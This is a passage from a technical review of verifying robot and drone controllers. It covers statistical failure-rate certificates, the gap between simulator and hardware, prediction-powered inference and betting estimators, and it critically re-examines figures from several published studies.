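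The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the starting ellipsoid for the cartpole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. Most of the difference between these figures comes from the number of dimensions. If they are ratios of volume, which the method is designed to maximise, both correspond to stretching each axis by an average factor of about 1.57. The volume ratio is this factor raised to the power of the number of dimensions, which is 4 for the cartpole and 12 for the quadrotor.

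The two regions also carry different guarantees. The proof for the starting ellipsoid covers every point, but only for a linear controller on a linear model. The guarantee for the enlarged region uses a more detailed nonlinear simulator but allows 1% of runs to fail. The linear controller might also work well beyond its ellipsoid, since the Lyapunov proof doesn't show that the controller fails outside it.

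The comparison with reinforcement learning is more direct, because every controller faced the same statistical check. Curcio and colleagues trained four kinds of controller by reinforcement learning with domain randomisation, three of them with some extra provision for safety. None of the four passed the check. They broke a limit in 15% to 54% of runs in the enlarged quadrotor region, and in 5% to 48% even in the starting region. The training budgets differed greatly, however. For the quadrotor, reinforcement learning took about 10 hours on one processor core, while the new method took about 14 hours on up to 1,000 cores.

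### Where the remaining failures can lie

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci certify that their simulated humanoid falls or earns too little reward from at most 1% of starting states. This is weaker than their statement that the controller guarantees the humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state. As in the crosswind example, those states could form one small region in which the controller always fails.

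In the quadrotor example, the starting ellipsoid makes up 1/224 of the final region, or 0.45%, so a controller that crashed from every state in that ellipsoid and from none outside it would still meet the 1% limit. Curcio and colleagues also report no violations in the starting region, which makes this pocket of failures unlikely if they tested the final controller there. Other pockets of the same size could remain. If each run has a 0.1% chance of sampling a given pocket, there is about an even chance of all 688 runs missing it.

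Uniform sampling also puts very few starts near the set point. In twelve dimensions, an ellipsoid half as wide in every direction has 1/4,096 of the volume, so most tests of 688 runs would include no start inside it. A hovering quadrotor spends most of its time inside this smaller ellipsoid. Runs that start further out do enter it, but they test only the states they pass through on the way to the set point.

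The certificate should state the test distribution, because the failure rate can rise when the mix of conditions changes. If no scenario is more than c times as likely in service as in the test, the failure rate in service is at most c × e. With c = 20, the 1% limit becomes 20%.

Engineers can shrink the largest pocket of failures that testing might miss by dividing the region into cells and testing each one separately. With 100 equally likely cells and an overall error probability of 0.1% split evenly among them, each cell needs 1,146 failure-free runs, or 114,600 in total. A pocket inside one cell could then cover at most 1% of that cell, or 0.01% of the region. This many runs is practical on a fast simulator, though 100 cells divide a twelve-dimensional region only coarsely. A Lyapunov or barrier proof would rule out pockets entirely, but only for the model it uses.

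### Trials on real machines

Curcio and colleagues then tested three controllers on real hardware: the linear one, a neural network trained without noise, and another trained with random errors in its measurements and commands. The cartpole started 0.10, 0.20 or 0.28 metres from its target and ran for 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. They repeated each test with a powerful fan blowing on it.

| Steps to settle, from 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.28 m | Without fan | With fan |
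|---|---|---|
| Linear controller | 953 / 1,000 / 967 | 922 / 969 / 118 |
| Network trained without noise | 770 / 699 / 941 | 910 / 948 / 1,000 |
| Network trained with noise | 58 / 72 / 85 | 72 / 86 / 62 |

The network trained with noise settled in under two seconds every time. The one trained without noise performed less well, and from 0.28 metres with the fan it did worse than the linear controller. Both networks had passed the same statistical check with similar minimum rewards, so the check was of little use in predicting this difference.

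The quadrotor flew between a series of target points in an indoor cage measuring 4 by 4 by 2.5 metres, again with and without the fan. The network trained with noise had the lowest average tracking error in both conditions. The other network flew faster but less accurately. The linear controller was slower, and it failed with the fan on. It was the only one of the three with a mathematical proof, but the proof assumed a linear model and no wind.

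These results are good evidence that a controller trained and checked this way can work on a real machine, but they don't certify a failure rate. Even six random trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the cartpole controller fails less than about 39% of the time, and Curcio and colleagues chose the starting positions instead of drawing them at random. The fan also lay outside the simulated conditions, because the noise in training changed independently at every step, whereas a fan can push in the same direction for seconds. The certificates therefore gave no reason to expect the controllers' success in that wind.

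Curcio and colleagues argue that the size of the verified region indicates whether a controller is ready for use. Neither of the quadrotor controllers from the first round of enlargement completed the flight in a more realistic simulator from the drone's manufacturer, although both had passed the check on their smaller region. The final controllers completed it, but they had also received much more training, so the comparison can't show that the size of the region made the difference.

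A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, makes region size look less reliable. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) used the method to train very small networks, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units each, at 50 and 100 commands a second. Some networks controlled the machine alone, and others added a correction to the output of a fixed linear controller. On the quadrotor, the combined controllers passed the check at every network size. Their verified regions were also larger on average, covering 94% of the possible enlargement at 50 commands a second, compared with 82% for the networks alone.

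Cao and colleagues chose the best verified controller of each kind, weighting guaranteed reward and region size equally, and flew each one on the real quadrotor. The network alone completed the course, but the combined controller crashed at both command rates. On the real cartpole, the combined controller oscillated continuously at 100 commands a second, and a verified controller trained by reinforcement learning became severely unstable.

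A quadrotor controller that fails in at most 1% of flights should very rarely crash in a first trial, but this one did at both command rates. The flights were not random draws from the verified region, which could explain the crashes, but more likely the simulated failure rate did not carry over to the real aircraft. Cao and colleagues blame the fixed linear controller, which relied on an inaccurate model of the aircraft and could not adapt. The problem had not appeared in the manufacturer's simulator either, where the combined controller outperformed the network that later completed the real course.

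## Measuring the gap between simulator and machine

The quadrotor controller that crashed at both command rates had passed its statistical check only in a simulator. Before simulated tests can support a claim about a real machine, engineers have to measure how much the machine's behavior differs from the simulator's predictions. They can then repeat the verification with an error of that size included.

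### The largest one-step error

The simplest way to measure the gap is to give the simulator and the machine the same command from the same state, then compare their states one step later. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) used this comparison to derive a guarantee in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. They tested it on a quadruped and on the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory at Georgia Tech.

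Both robots share one model, which has only a position and a heading, with no wheels, legs or mass. It moves forwards at the commanded speed and turns at the commanded rate. On the quadruped, a built-in walking controller converts the same commands into leg movements.

If f(x, u) is the state that the model predicts one step after state x and command u, the one-step gap is the distance between the prediction and the result:

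gap(x, u) = ‖measured next state − f(x, u)‖

The method has four steps:

1. Draw a starting state and a command at random, run the machine for one step and record the gap.
2. Do this N times and keep the largest gap, Λ.
3. Add a random disturbance of size up to Λ to every step of the model.
4. Test the controller on the disturbed model in random scenarios.

The zero-failure rule gives the guarantee for Λ if a failure is defined as a gap larger than Λ. After N measurements, we can say with confidence 1 − (1 − e)^N that at most a fraction e of new gaps drawn in the same way will exceed Λ. On the Robotarium, 600 measurements gave Λ = 0.198, with e = 0.5% and 95% confidence. Akella and colleagues took 2,400 measurements in all, and fewer than 0.5% of them exceeded that value. For the quadruped they took 100 measurements, which supports e = 3% at the same confidence.

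The gap is a distance that combines metres and radians. A gap of 0.198 is large because the model can move at most 7 millimetres and turn about 0.1 radians in one step of 0.033 seconds.

The robots had to reach a goal within 200 steps without hitting anything. The Robotarium scenarios had ten fixed obstacles and three moving ones, and the quadruped's had five fixed ones. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before finding ones that met a 1% violation probability with 95% confidence. Trying that many makes it more likely that a bad controller passes by luck, but they also ran the final controllers through 20,000 simulated scenarios, and the results agreed with the claim.

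On hardware, the Robotarium controller then succeeded in all 40 random trials, and the quadruped's controller succeeded in all 10. Those trials alone show with 95% confidence only that the failure rates are below about 7% and 26%, respectively. Any stronger claim about the real robots depends on the measured gap between simulator and machine, and that argument has two weak points.

The guarantee for Λ covers a single step, allowing up to a 0.5% chance of an excessive gap. Over a 200-step run, those chances could add up to 100%, so the theorem doesn't rule out an excessive gap in every run. Limiting the chance to 1% per run would take about 60,000 one-step measurements, or 299 complete runs if engineers recorded the largest gap in each. But 299 real runs without a failure would certify the controller directly, without a simulator.

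The disturbances in step 3 also make the test too easy. The simulation draws a new one at random for each time step, so pushes in different directions largely cancel. Over 200 time steps, they typically add up to about 14 times the size of one push (the square root of 200), whereas a steady push in one direction, such as from a wheel that always pulls to the left, adds up to 200 times. A tougher test would check the controller against every disturbance up to Λ, including the same one repeated.

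### Comparing the scores of whole runs

Earlier that year, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, had compared whole runs instead of single steps. They commanded a quadruped to walk at speeds between 0.2 metres a second backwards and 0.3 forwards. A run earned a positive score if the robot didn't overshoot the commanded speed by much in the first half-second and then stayed close to it for the next second.

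The guarantee follows from a subtraction:

lowest real score ≥ lowest simulated score − largest difference between real and simulated scores

A search algorithm estimated both terms on the right, using the results so far to choose the next speed to test. Its guarantee assumes a limit on how irregularly the score can vary with speed.

In the laboratory, the bound was 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091. The simulator alone predicted a pass at every speed, but the corrected bound allowed for a failure. The worst laboratory run failed, with a score of −0.0454. Akella and colleagues think the battery was losing voltage, so the motors could no longer reach the highest speed. The measured difference can include an effect like this even if the simulator doesn't model the battery, because the real runs include it.

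Comparing whole runs also avoids the need to work out how one-step errors build up. But the result applies only to one controller doing one task, and here the only condition that varied was the commanded speed.

### Gaps that vary with state and command

A single value of Λ treats the whole operating range as if it were as badly modelled as its worst point. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replaced it with a simulation-gap function w(x, u), which can be small where the model is good and large where it is poor. For each state variable, it satisfies

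|target's next state − f(x, u)| ≤ w(x, u)

for every state x and command u in the range. The "target" in their experiments is a detailed simulator standing in for the machine.

To find w, they choose sample states so that every state in the range is within a distance ε of at least one of them. From each sample state, they run the model and the target with every command on a finite list. They then fit a formula that is at least as large as every measured gap, and add a margin of L × ε to cover the states in between. L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a quantity can change between nearby states. Here L is the sum of two such limits, one for the gap and one for the fitted formula.

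Sangeerth and colleagues describe the result as 100% correct, but its correctness depends on L, which they estimate from data. A finite sample can miss a sudden change, such as a wheel starting to slip. If the gap jumps when a foot hits the ground, no finite L exists.

Close sampling also requires many samples, especially for systems with many state variables. For a pendulum with two state variables, reducing ε from 0.011 to 0.0022 cut the largest bound on the error in angular speed from 0.203 to 0.056. Spacing samples five times as closely takes 25 times as many in two dimensions, and would take about 244 million times as many for a quadrotor with twelve state variables.

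In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) replaced the formula with a neural network, so engineers don't have to guess the formula's shape. Training pushes the network's output above every measured gap while limiting its Lipschitz constant. This version also allows commands to vary continuously, so the bound needs an extra margin to cover the spacing between sampled commands. In one test, on a robot with Mecanum wheels, which let it drive sideways, the fitted gap was at most 0.11 metres in one direction and 0.08 metres in the other. The published constants add a margin of about 0.20 metres, so most of the final bound comes from the sample spacing rather than measured error.

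Both versions assume that the target always responds the same way to the same command. Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, can add random sensor and motor errors. In 1,000 Gazebo runs from one starting point, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot, using a controller designed by the 2024 method, hit an obstacle 44 times.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, bound the gap between the model and the target's average next state. They run each combination of state and command 1,000 times and average the resulting next states. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that this mean is far from the true average. The method assumes a known limit on the variance of the next state, and known Lipschitz constants for the model, the sample mean and the fitted formula. It also needs a sample within ε of every state.

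For the TurtleBot, the allowed error probabilities for its two position coordinates and its heading add up to 4.05%, which leaves a guarantee of 95.95%. The same calculation for a pendulum gives a guarantee of 93.8%. A TurtleBot controller designed with the new gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

The 95.95% guarantee applies only to the average path, so individual runs can still hit a wall that the average path clears by 10 centimetres. The theorem also covers only one combination of state and command at a time. Adding the 4.05% chance of error for each new combination reaches 100% after 25 steps, or a quarter of a second of driving. The 1,000 collision-free runs are better evidence than this guarantee, since they show with 95% confidence that the controller fails less than 0.3% of the time from that starting point in Gazebo.

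Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. All three papers compute their controllers with a design tool that allows for errors within the bound, but the bounds are large compared with how far the robots can move:

| Robot | Length of one step | Farthest the model can move in a step | Bound on position error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot (2024) | 0.01 s | 0.01 m | about 0.06 m |
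| Mecanum robot (2025) | 0.3 s | 0.3 m in each direction | about 0.3 m in each direction |
| TurtleBot (2026) | 0.01 s | 0.01 m | about 0.11 m |

If an error could push the TurtleBot 11 centimetres at every step while its own command moved it only 1 centimetre, no controller could be guaranteed to avoid an obstacle. But the controllers worked in Gazebo, so the design tool may have used a longer step or a tighter bound than those published. The published variance limits also give about 57% in the paper's own formula, not 95.95%. An assessor would have to resolve both discrepancies before relying on the result.

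The more basic limitation is that none of these experiments used a real robot. The 2026 case studies replace reality with a better simulator, with Gazebo for the TurtleBot and PyBullet for the pendulum. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that such a simulator closely matches the real system, and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work. The bound from model to simulator would still be useful then, because engineers could add it to a measured bound from simulator to robot to get a bound on the total gap.

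### How small errors grow

A one-step bound is useful only with an argument about what happens over many steps. Suppose the model is wrong by at most w at each step, and the controlled machine multiplies any difference between two states by at most a at each step. After T steps, the error is at most

w × (1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1))

With w = 0.1 millimetres and 100 steps, the limit is about 1 millimetre for a = 0.9, 1 centimetre for a = 1 and 26 centimetres for a = 1.05. A controller that pulls the machine back towards its intended path has a < 1. The same modelling error can therefore be harmless under one controller and serious under another.

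When the next state is partly random, the simulator and the machine each have a probability distribution over next states. One measure of how much these distributions differ is total variation, the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. If the chance of a crash is 1% in the simulator and 3% on the machine, the total variation is at least 0.02.

Suppose the total variation between simulated and real next states is at most δ, whatever the state and command. The cost c is between 0 and 1 at each step, so with a discount factor γ the total cost is at most 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 100. Let Real(x) and Sim(x) be the expected total costs of one controller that starts from state x on the machine and in the simulator:

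Real(x) = c(x) + γ × (average of Real over the real next states)

Sim(x) = c(x) + γ × (average of Sim over the simulated next states)

To bound the difference between them, change the first line into the second in two moves. Averaging Real over the simulated next states, instead of the real ones, changes the average by at most δ/(1 − γ), because Real is never negative and never more than 1/(1 − γ). Replacing Real with Sim inside the average then changes it by at most D, the largest difference between Real and Sim at any state. Both changes are multiplied by γ, so

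D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD

and solving for D gives

D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, this is 0.00099/0.0001 = 9.9. A simulator that is off by 0.1 percentage points at each step can be off by 9.9 in the total, on a scale of 100.

That isn't caused by a loose proof. An aircraft might never crash in the simulator but have a 0.1% chance of crashing at each real step, and incur a cost of 1 at every step after a crash. Its simulated cost would be 0 and its real expected cost would be 9.0.

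Failure rates over complete runs are simpler to correct. A failure is an event, so its real and simulated probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance between real and simulated outcomes. If a controller has a certified failure rate of 0.01 in the simulator and this distance is at most 0.05, its real failure rate could be as high as 0.06. More simulated runs can reduce the 0.01 but not the 0.05.

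A one-step difference of δ allows a difference of up to Tδ over T steps. A one-minute flight at 100 commands a second has 6,000 steps, so keeping the total difference within 0.05 requires δ to be below about 8 in a million.

Total variation has a serious drawback for machines with little randomness. If the simulator and the machine each have only one possible next state, and those states differ even slightly, the total variation is 1, its maximum. Bounds based on distance, such as the one As and colleagues used for the race car and the quadruped, avoid this by treating small errors as small. So do bisimulation metrics, which researchers have proposed for digital twins of radio networks. But distance-based bounds need a limit on how sharply future cost can change with the state, and near an obstacle a few millimetres can decide whether there is a collision.

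### Other places and other controllers

In their gait tests, Akella and colleagues measured the gap in four places with the same quadruped, simulator and walking controller. The largest difference in score was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a ramp of about 4 degrees, and the values for grass and sand fell between these. Using the laboratory figure for the ramp would put the lowest possible score there at −0.091, but the ramp's own figure gives −0.113.

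The robot also failed for a different reason outdoors. It slipped on the grass, whereas in the laboratory it had fallen short of its commanded speed, probably because of the battery. More laboratory runs would not have shown how slippery the grass was.

A new controller raises the same problem even in the same place, because it puts the machine in different states and issues different commands. For each measurement in their Robotarium tests, Akella and colleagues drove a robot to a random point, stopped it and gave it a random command. But a controller steering between obstacles gives most of its commands while the robot is already moving.

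The guarantee also allows 0.5% of gaps to exceed Λ by any amount. If these all occur in sharp turns at full speed, the gap will exceed Λ far more than 0.5% of the time for a controller that often makes such turns. The measurements set no limit on the gap for combinations of state and command that the test never included.

A retrained controller may also exploit simulator errors that the old one never triggered, and a gap measured under the old controller would not include them.

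### Which simulator errors mattered on a boat

Matched trials can show which errors are worth fixing. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) trained a controller for a 1.35-metre catamaran that collects floating waste and steers by running its two thrusters at different speeds. They used one simulator for training, then ran the same tests in a second simulator, Gazebo, and on the water.

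Each test used 15 target points, 3 to 9 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side. The boat succeeded if it passed within 15 centimetres of the target on its first approach. Batista and colleagues ran the test under 14 conditions, with 210 runs in simulation and 210 on the water. They calculated the target's position instead of detecting it with the camera, so that both sets of runs used the same targets and any difference in results came mainly from the boat's motion, thrusters and timing.

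The original simulator's most important error was omitting a limit on how quickly the thruster command can change. An electronic unit on the boat imposes this limit, so going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. Batista and colleagues found the limit by measuring the signals that the unit sent to the motors, and added it to both simulators. For comparison, they also trained a second controller without the limit, then tested it with the limit in Gazebo and on the boat.

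| Condition | Targets reached out of 15 (Gazebo / water) | Thruster effort per metre (Gazebo / water) | Unnecessary turning in radians (Gazebo / water) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15 / 15 | 32.5 / 32.9 | 0.21 / 0.18 |
| Position data 0.1 seconds late | 15 / 15 | 31.3 / 32.9 | 0.31 / 0.21 |
| Target position wrong by up to 50 camera pixels | 15 / 15 | 32.5 / 33.6 | 0.50 / 0.36 |
| Extra load, 10 cm off centre | 15 / 15 | 35.6 / 41.0 | 0.25 / 0.28 |
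| Right thruster command halved | 15 / 14 | 52.2 / 53.1 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Trained without the thruster limit | 14 / 11 | 58.5 / 64.4 | 2.22 / 2.15 |
| Trained without the limit, and position data late | 10 / 9 | 60.4 / 64.0 | 2.31 / 2.06 |

The controller trained without the limit swung from side to side. It did more than ten times as much unnecessary turning as the other controller did in normal conditions, and used nearly twice the effort. Late position data had little effect on the controller trained with the limit, and nor did camera errors of 50 pixels, compared with about 10 in practice. The extra load caused no failures, but the boat needed 15% more effort than Gazebo predicted, probably because the simulated drag was wrong.

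The controller trained with the limit reached 179 of its 180 targets on the water. The targets and conditions came from a fixed list, so this result doesn't bound the failure rate for other targets or in rougher water. If they had been drawn at random from the operating range, the result would have shown with 95% confidence that the failure rate across that range was below about 2.6%.

The gap also varied with the controller. In normal conditions, the success rates in Gazebo and on the water were identical for the controller trained with the limit, but differed by 0.20, or three runs out of 15, for the one trained without it. That difference could be chance. The published gaps may also hide some disagreement. Batista and colleagues define the gap as the average absolute difference between matched runs, but the values they report equal the differences between the two averages, which can be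 smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel.

A controller can perform badly even when the simulator predicts its behavior accurately. Gazebo predicted 2.22 radians of unnecessary turning for the second controller, close to the 2.15 radians on the water, because by then the simulator included the thruster limit. Testing the controller in this corrected simulator would have revealed the problem before the boat was launched. A simulator without the limit would have reproduced the conditions the controller had trained in.

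Batista and colleagues recommend modelling the thrusters accurately first, then the drag of the water, and spending less effort on camera noise, but they warn against applying this ranking to other machines. At the boat's usual speed of half a metre a second, position data that arrives 0.1 seconds late is out by 5 centimetres, well within the 15-centimetre tolerance. With the same delay, a Crazyflie controller issuing 100 commands a second would be working from data ten commands old.

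## Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Subtracting the largest measured gap from every simulated score gives a safe but often pessimistic bound. If engineers only need to know a controller's average performance, they can use a few real trials to estimate the simulator's average error, then correct for it. The correction is valid even when the simulator is badly wrong, although a poor simulator doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed.

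### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians developed this correction, called prediction-powered inference, for problems where accurate answers are much harder to get than approximate ones. To classify galaxies, for example, people label a few images and a computer vision model labels all of them. The few images with both labels show how far off the model is on average. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to robots, with real trials in place of the human labels and simulated trials in place of the model's.

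Engineers draw n conditions at random from the operating range and run the controller twice in each, once on the machine and once in the simulator. Let Y be the real score and f the simulated score in the same condition, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The engineers also run N more conditions from the same distribution in the simulator alone. Then

estimate = average of f over the N simulated trials + average of (Y − f) over the n paired trials

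Suppose the controller succeeds in 80% of a very large number of simulated trials. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds 45 times in the simulator and 39 times on the machine. The average error is −6/60, or −0.10, so the estimate is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The real trials alone would give 39/60, or 0.65. The corrected estimate is higher because the 60 conditions were harder than usual, with a simulated success rate of 75% instead of 80%.

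Bias in the simulator does not bias the estimate. Let μ be the true average score on the machine and s the average score in the simulator. The first term of the estimate has expected value s and the second has expected value μ − s, so their sum has expected value μ for any s. A poor simulator does widen the confidence interval, because the differences Y − f vary more when real and simulated results often disagree.

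This argument requires the paired conditions to be a random sample from the same distribution as the others. Engineers also have to finish tuning the simulator before they use the paired results. If they tune it until those 60 trials match, the measured error will be close to zero even if the simulator is wrong everywhere else.

A weight λ controls how much the simulated results count:

estimate = average of Y + λ × (average of f over the N simulated trials − average of f over the n paired trials)

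Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and λ = 0 ignores the simulator. With unlimited simulated trials, the best weight is λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f, where ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, and σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores. The standard error is then

σ_Y × √(1 − ρ²) / √n

For a true success rate of 0.7, σ_Y is √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.458, so 60 real trials alone have a standard error of 0.059. A correlation of 0.8 multiplies this by 0.6, which gives about 0.035. The λ = 1 column below assumes that simulated scores vary as much as real ones.

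| Correlation | Standard error, best λ | Standard error, λ = 1 | Real trials needed without a simulator to match the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.059 | 0.084 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.059 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 167 |
| 0.95 | 0.018 | 0.019 | about 615 |

If simulated and real outcomes are uncorrelated, the best weight λ is zero, and the simulated trials don't improve the estimate. Using λ = 1 makes the estimate worse than using the real trials alone. Engineers don't know the correlation in advance, and if they estimate the best weight from the same few real trials, the interval's stated confidence is only approximate.

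### Tests on robot arms

Badithela and colleagues tested two controllers on a Franka Panda robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. The first was a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a series of movements, trained on 200 demonstrations with a toy tomato. The second was π0, a large general-purpose robot model, which they fine-tuned on seven objects. They tried both on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph for the paired simulations. The extra simulations used up to 2,100 other objects from a public collection.

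Each trial received a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a grasp. The tests used 60 paired trials, λ = 1 and 90% confidence.

| Controller | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

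For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width with real trials alone would take about 82 objects, if the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. Each score for this controller was an average over five starting positions, so the 60 paired trials took 300 runs on the real arm.

The variances in the table suggest that the interval could have narrowed by 28%, twice as much as it did. It probably narrowed less because the guarantee has to hold for any number of trials. The calculation has to allow for the most extreme value that a corrected score could take, and the correction widens the range of possible scores. Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulated trials for π0 by reusing objects, but the interval stopped narrowing once the 60 pairs became the main source of uncertainty.

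In the three easier positions, π0 averaged a real score of 0.983. Its scores hardly varied, which left little for the simulator to predict. A controller ready for certification would probably look more like π0 than like the other two.

The extra objects may also have violated one of the method's assumptions. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the models of the real objects and 0.772 on the extra objects. It averaged 0.825 in the real trials, so the corrected estimate is 0.772 + (0.825 − 0.820), or about 0.78. Badithela and colleagues treat the 120 real objects as representative of the distribution they care about, but the extra objects seem to have been harder. An interval based on 60 trials is wide enough to include the true value despite an error of 0.05, but with many more trials it would narrow around the wrong value.

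Checking whether an interval contains the true average requires knowing that average, so the paper also reports a test in which a second simulator with different lighting stood in for reality. The test compared the paper's method with control variates, a method that estimates the weight from the data. The control-variate intervals could miss the true average more often as the number of simulated trials grew.

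Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain from prediction-powered inference in *Beyond Binary Success*. They tested π0 and a later version, π0.5, on a delicate grasping task, using a simulated scene reconstructed from a phone scan. Each model completed three sets of 20 paired trials. For π0.5, the success rate in the real trials ranged from 55% to 75% across the sets, compared with 65% in a larger real sample. The correction changed the 55% estimate to 66% and reduced the standard deviation between sets from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6. For π0, the standard deviation fell from 5.8 points to 2.9.

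The published counts don't explain such a large improvement. Of the 60 paired trials for π0.5, 29 succeeded both on the robot and in simulation, 12 only on the robot, 7 only in simulation and 12 in neither. The correlation between real and simulated outcomes is therefore about 0.32. At that correlation, the best weight would reduce the standard error by only 5%, and λ = 1 would increase it by about 20%. A standard deviation calculated from three sets is very uncertain, so much of the improvement may be due to chance.

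### Weighting real trials with bets

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, average only real results, and use simulators to decide how much each one counts. Before every real trial, their algorithm places a mathematical bet on whether the score will be above or below the current estimate:

1. A bank of simulators predicts the average score m and the variance v. Simulators that predicted earlier real scores well have more influence.
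2. The stake is the distance between m and the current estimate, divided by v and multiplied by a caution factor of at most 1. The stake itself cannot exceed 1.
3. The robot performs the trial. A running total called wealth grows if the bet was right and shrinks if it was wrong.
4. The new estimate is the average of all the real scores so far, weighted by their stakes.

Equal stakes give the ordinary average. Mahboob and colleagues prove that unequal stakes give a lower expected squared error than this average only if they reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce.

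If the trials are independent draws from one distribution, every upcoming score has the same variance when the algorithm places its bet, so equal weights are best and it is not obvious how the stakes could reduce the variance. They probably help because they shrink as the estimate approaches the simulators' prediction. With v = 0.04 and no extra caution, a distance of 0.02 gives a stake of 0.5, but a distance of 0.002 gives only 0.05. Later results therefore hardly move an estimate that already agrees with the simulators. This helps if the prediction is accurate, but otherwise it can keep the estimate at the wrong value.

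The experiments fit this explanation. In one, a small robot arm moved a bucket 102 millimetres, and Mahboob and colleagues measured the placement error in 119 real trials. Their "simulators" were banks of invented probability distributions with no model of the arm. After up to 30 real trials, most banks gave a better estimate than the ordinary average, but one deliberately skewed towards low values did not. The comparison is fairly weak evidence, because its 90 sets of 30 trials overlapped and the "true" error was the average of the same 119 trials.

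They also tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot and compared it with their own version of Badithela and colleagues' method. With 30 paired trials and only 20 extra simulations, prediction-powered inference did worse than the ordinary average of the real scores. With 3,200, it beat that average and roughly matched the betting method.

The main drawback of betting for certification is that it produces an estimate without a confidence interval. Growing wealth is some evidence that the bets are informative, because if they have no advantage, wealth has at most a 5% chance of growing from 1 to 20. Deployment tests that engineers can stop at any time rely on the same principle. But Mahboob and colleagues caution that wealth doesn't measure the probability that the estimate is better than an ordinary average.

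### Simulator errors that more trials don't remove

*Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) examines which simulator errors real experiments can fix. One example is a programme that sends vans to different neighbourhoods to test people for HIV. If its planners had sent vans only where they expected many cases, the records would show vans finding many cases, and a simulator fitted to those records would overestimate how many a van would find elsewhere.

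For any state and action, they bound the error in the simulator's predicted reward by the sum of two terms:

|simulated reward − real reward| ≤ shift + misspecification

The shift arises because hidden conditions, such as how common HIV is in a neighbourhood, differ between the records and the new plan's use. Sending vans at random can remove this error, which more records of the old kind cannot do, because the choice of neighbourhood no longer depends on what the planners expected. Misspecification is the error from a simulator that does not reproduce the relationships in its own calibration data, for instance because its equations have the wrong form. Parikh and colleagues claim that no further interaction with the real world can reduce it.

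A quadrotor simulator that doesn't model the battery has this kind of error. More flights could improve its values for mass and drag, but no values will make the thrust fall as the battery drains. The claim applies only while the simulator's equations stay the same. Engineers who notice the remaining error can add what is missing to the equations, as Batista and colleagues did with the limit on their boat's thrusters.

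Prediction-powered inference can give the right average even with a misspecified simulator, because it corrects the simulated score using the real trials. In the gait tests of Akella and colleagues, for example, the real trials include the effect of a weak battery even if the simulator doesn't. The correction leaves the simulator itself unchanged, so a retrained controller still needs new paired trials.

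Parikh and colleagues also show that passive learning can cause a lasting loss in performance, because a controller collects no data about states it never visits, however long it runs. In a version of the HIV example, a corridor separates a well-tested region from a poorly tested one, and the controller reaches the second region only if it explores deliberately.

### Corners that no real trial visits

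Paired trials can similarly miss part of the operating range. Suppose engineers draw the quadrotor's payload uniformly between 0 and 8 grams and the wind uniformly between 0 and 2 metres a second. On average, one flight in 64 will combine a payload above 7 grams with wind above 1.75 metres a second, so 60 real flights have a 39% chance of including no such flight.

If the aircraft always succeeds in the corner in simulation but always crashes there in reality, those crashes lower the true success rate by about 1.6 percentage points. With a standard error of 0.035, the 95% interval extends about 7 percentage points either side of the estimate, so it could easily contain the true average even if every real flight in the corner crashes. Thousands of simulated flights in the corner would not help, because the correction applied to them would come entirely from real flights in other conditions.

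The method therefore certifies only an average over the distribution from which engineers drew the real trials. A limit for one corner of the operating range requires real flights in that corner. With 64 equal cells and 60 paired flights in each, that would take 3,840 real flights.

Badithela and colleagues suggest choosing more real trials where the simulator is less accurate, but leave this to future work. Engineers who do this must give those trials less weight when averaging over the whole range, because they chose them more often.

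### How many real trials rare failures need

An interval of 7 percentage points either side is too wide to show that a controller fails less than 1% of the time. By the zero-failure rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes 299 real trials without a failure. A 5% limit takes 59 trials, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. For the 1% limit, allowing one failure raises the number of trials to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628.

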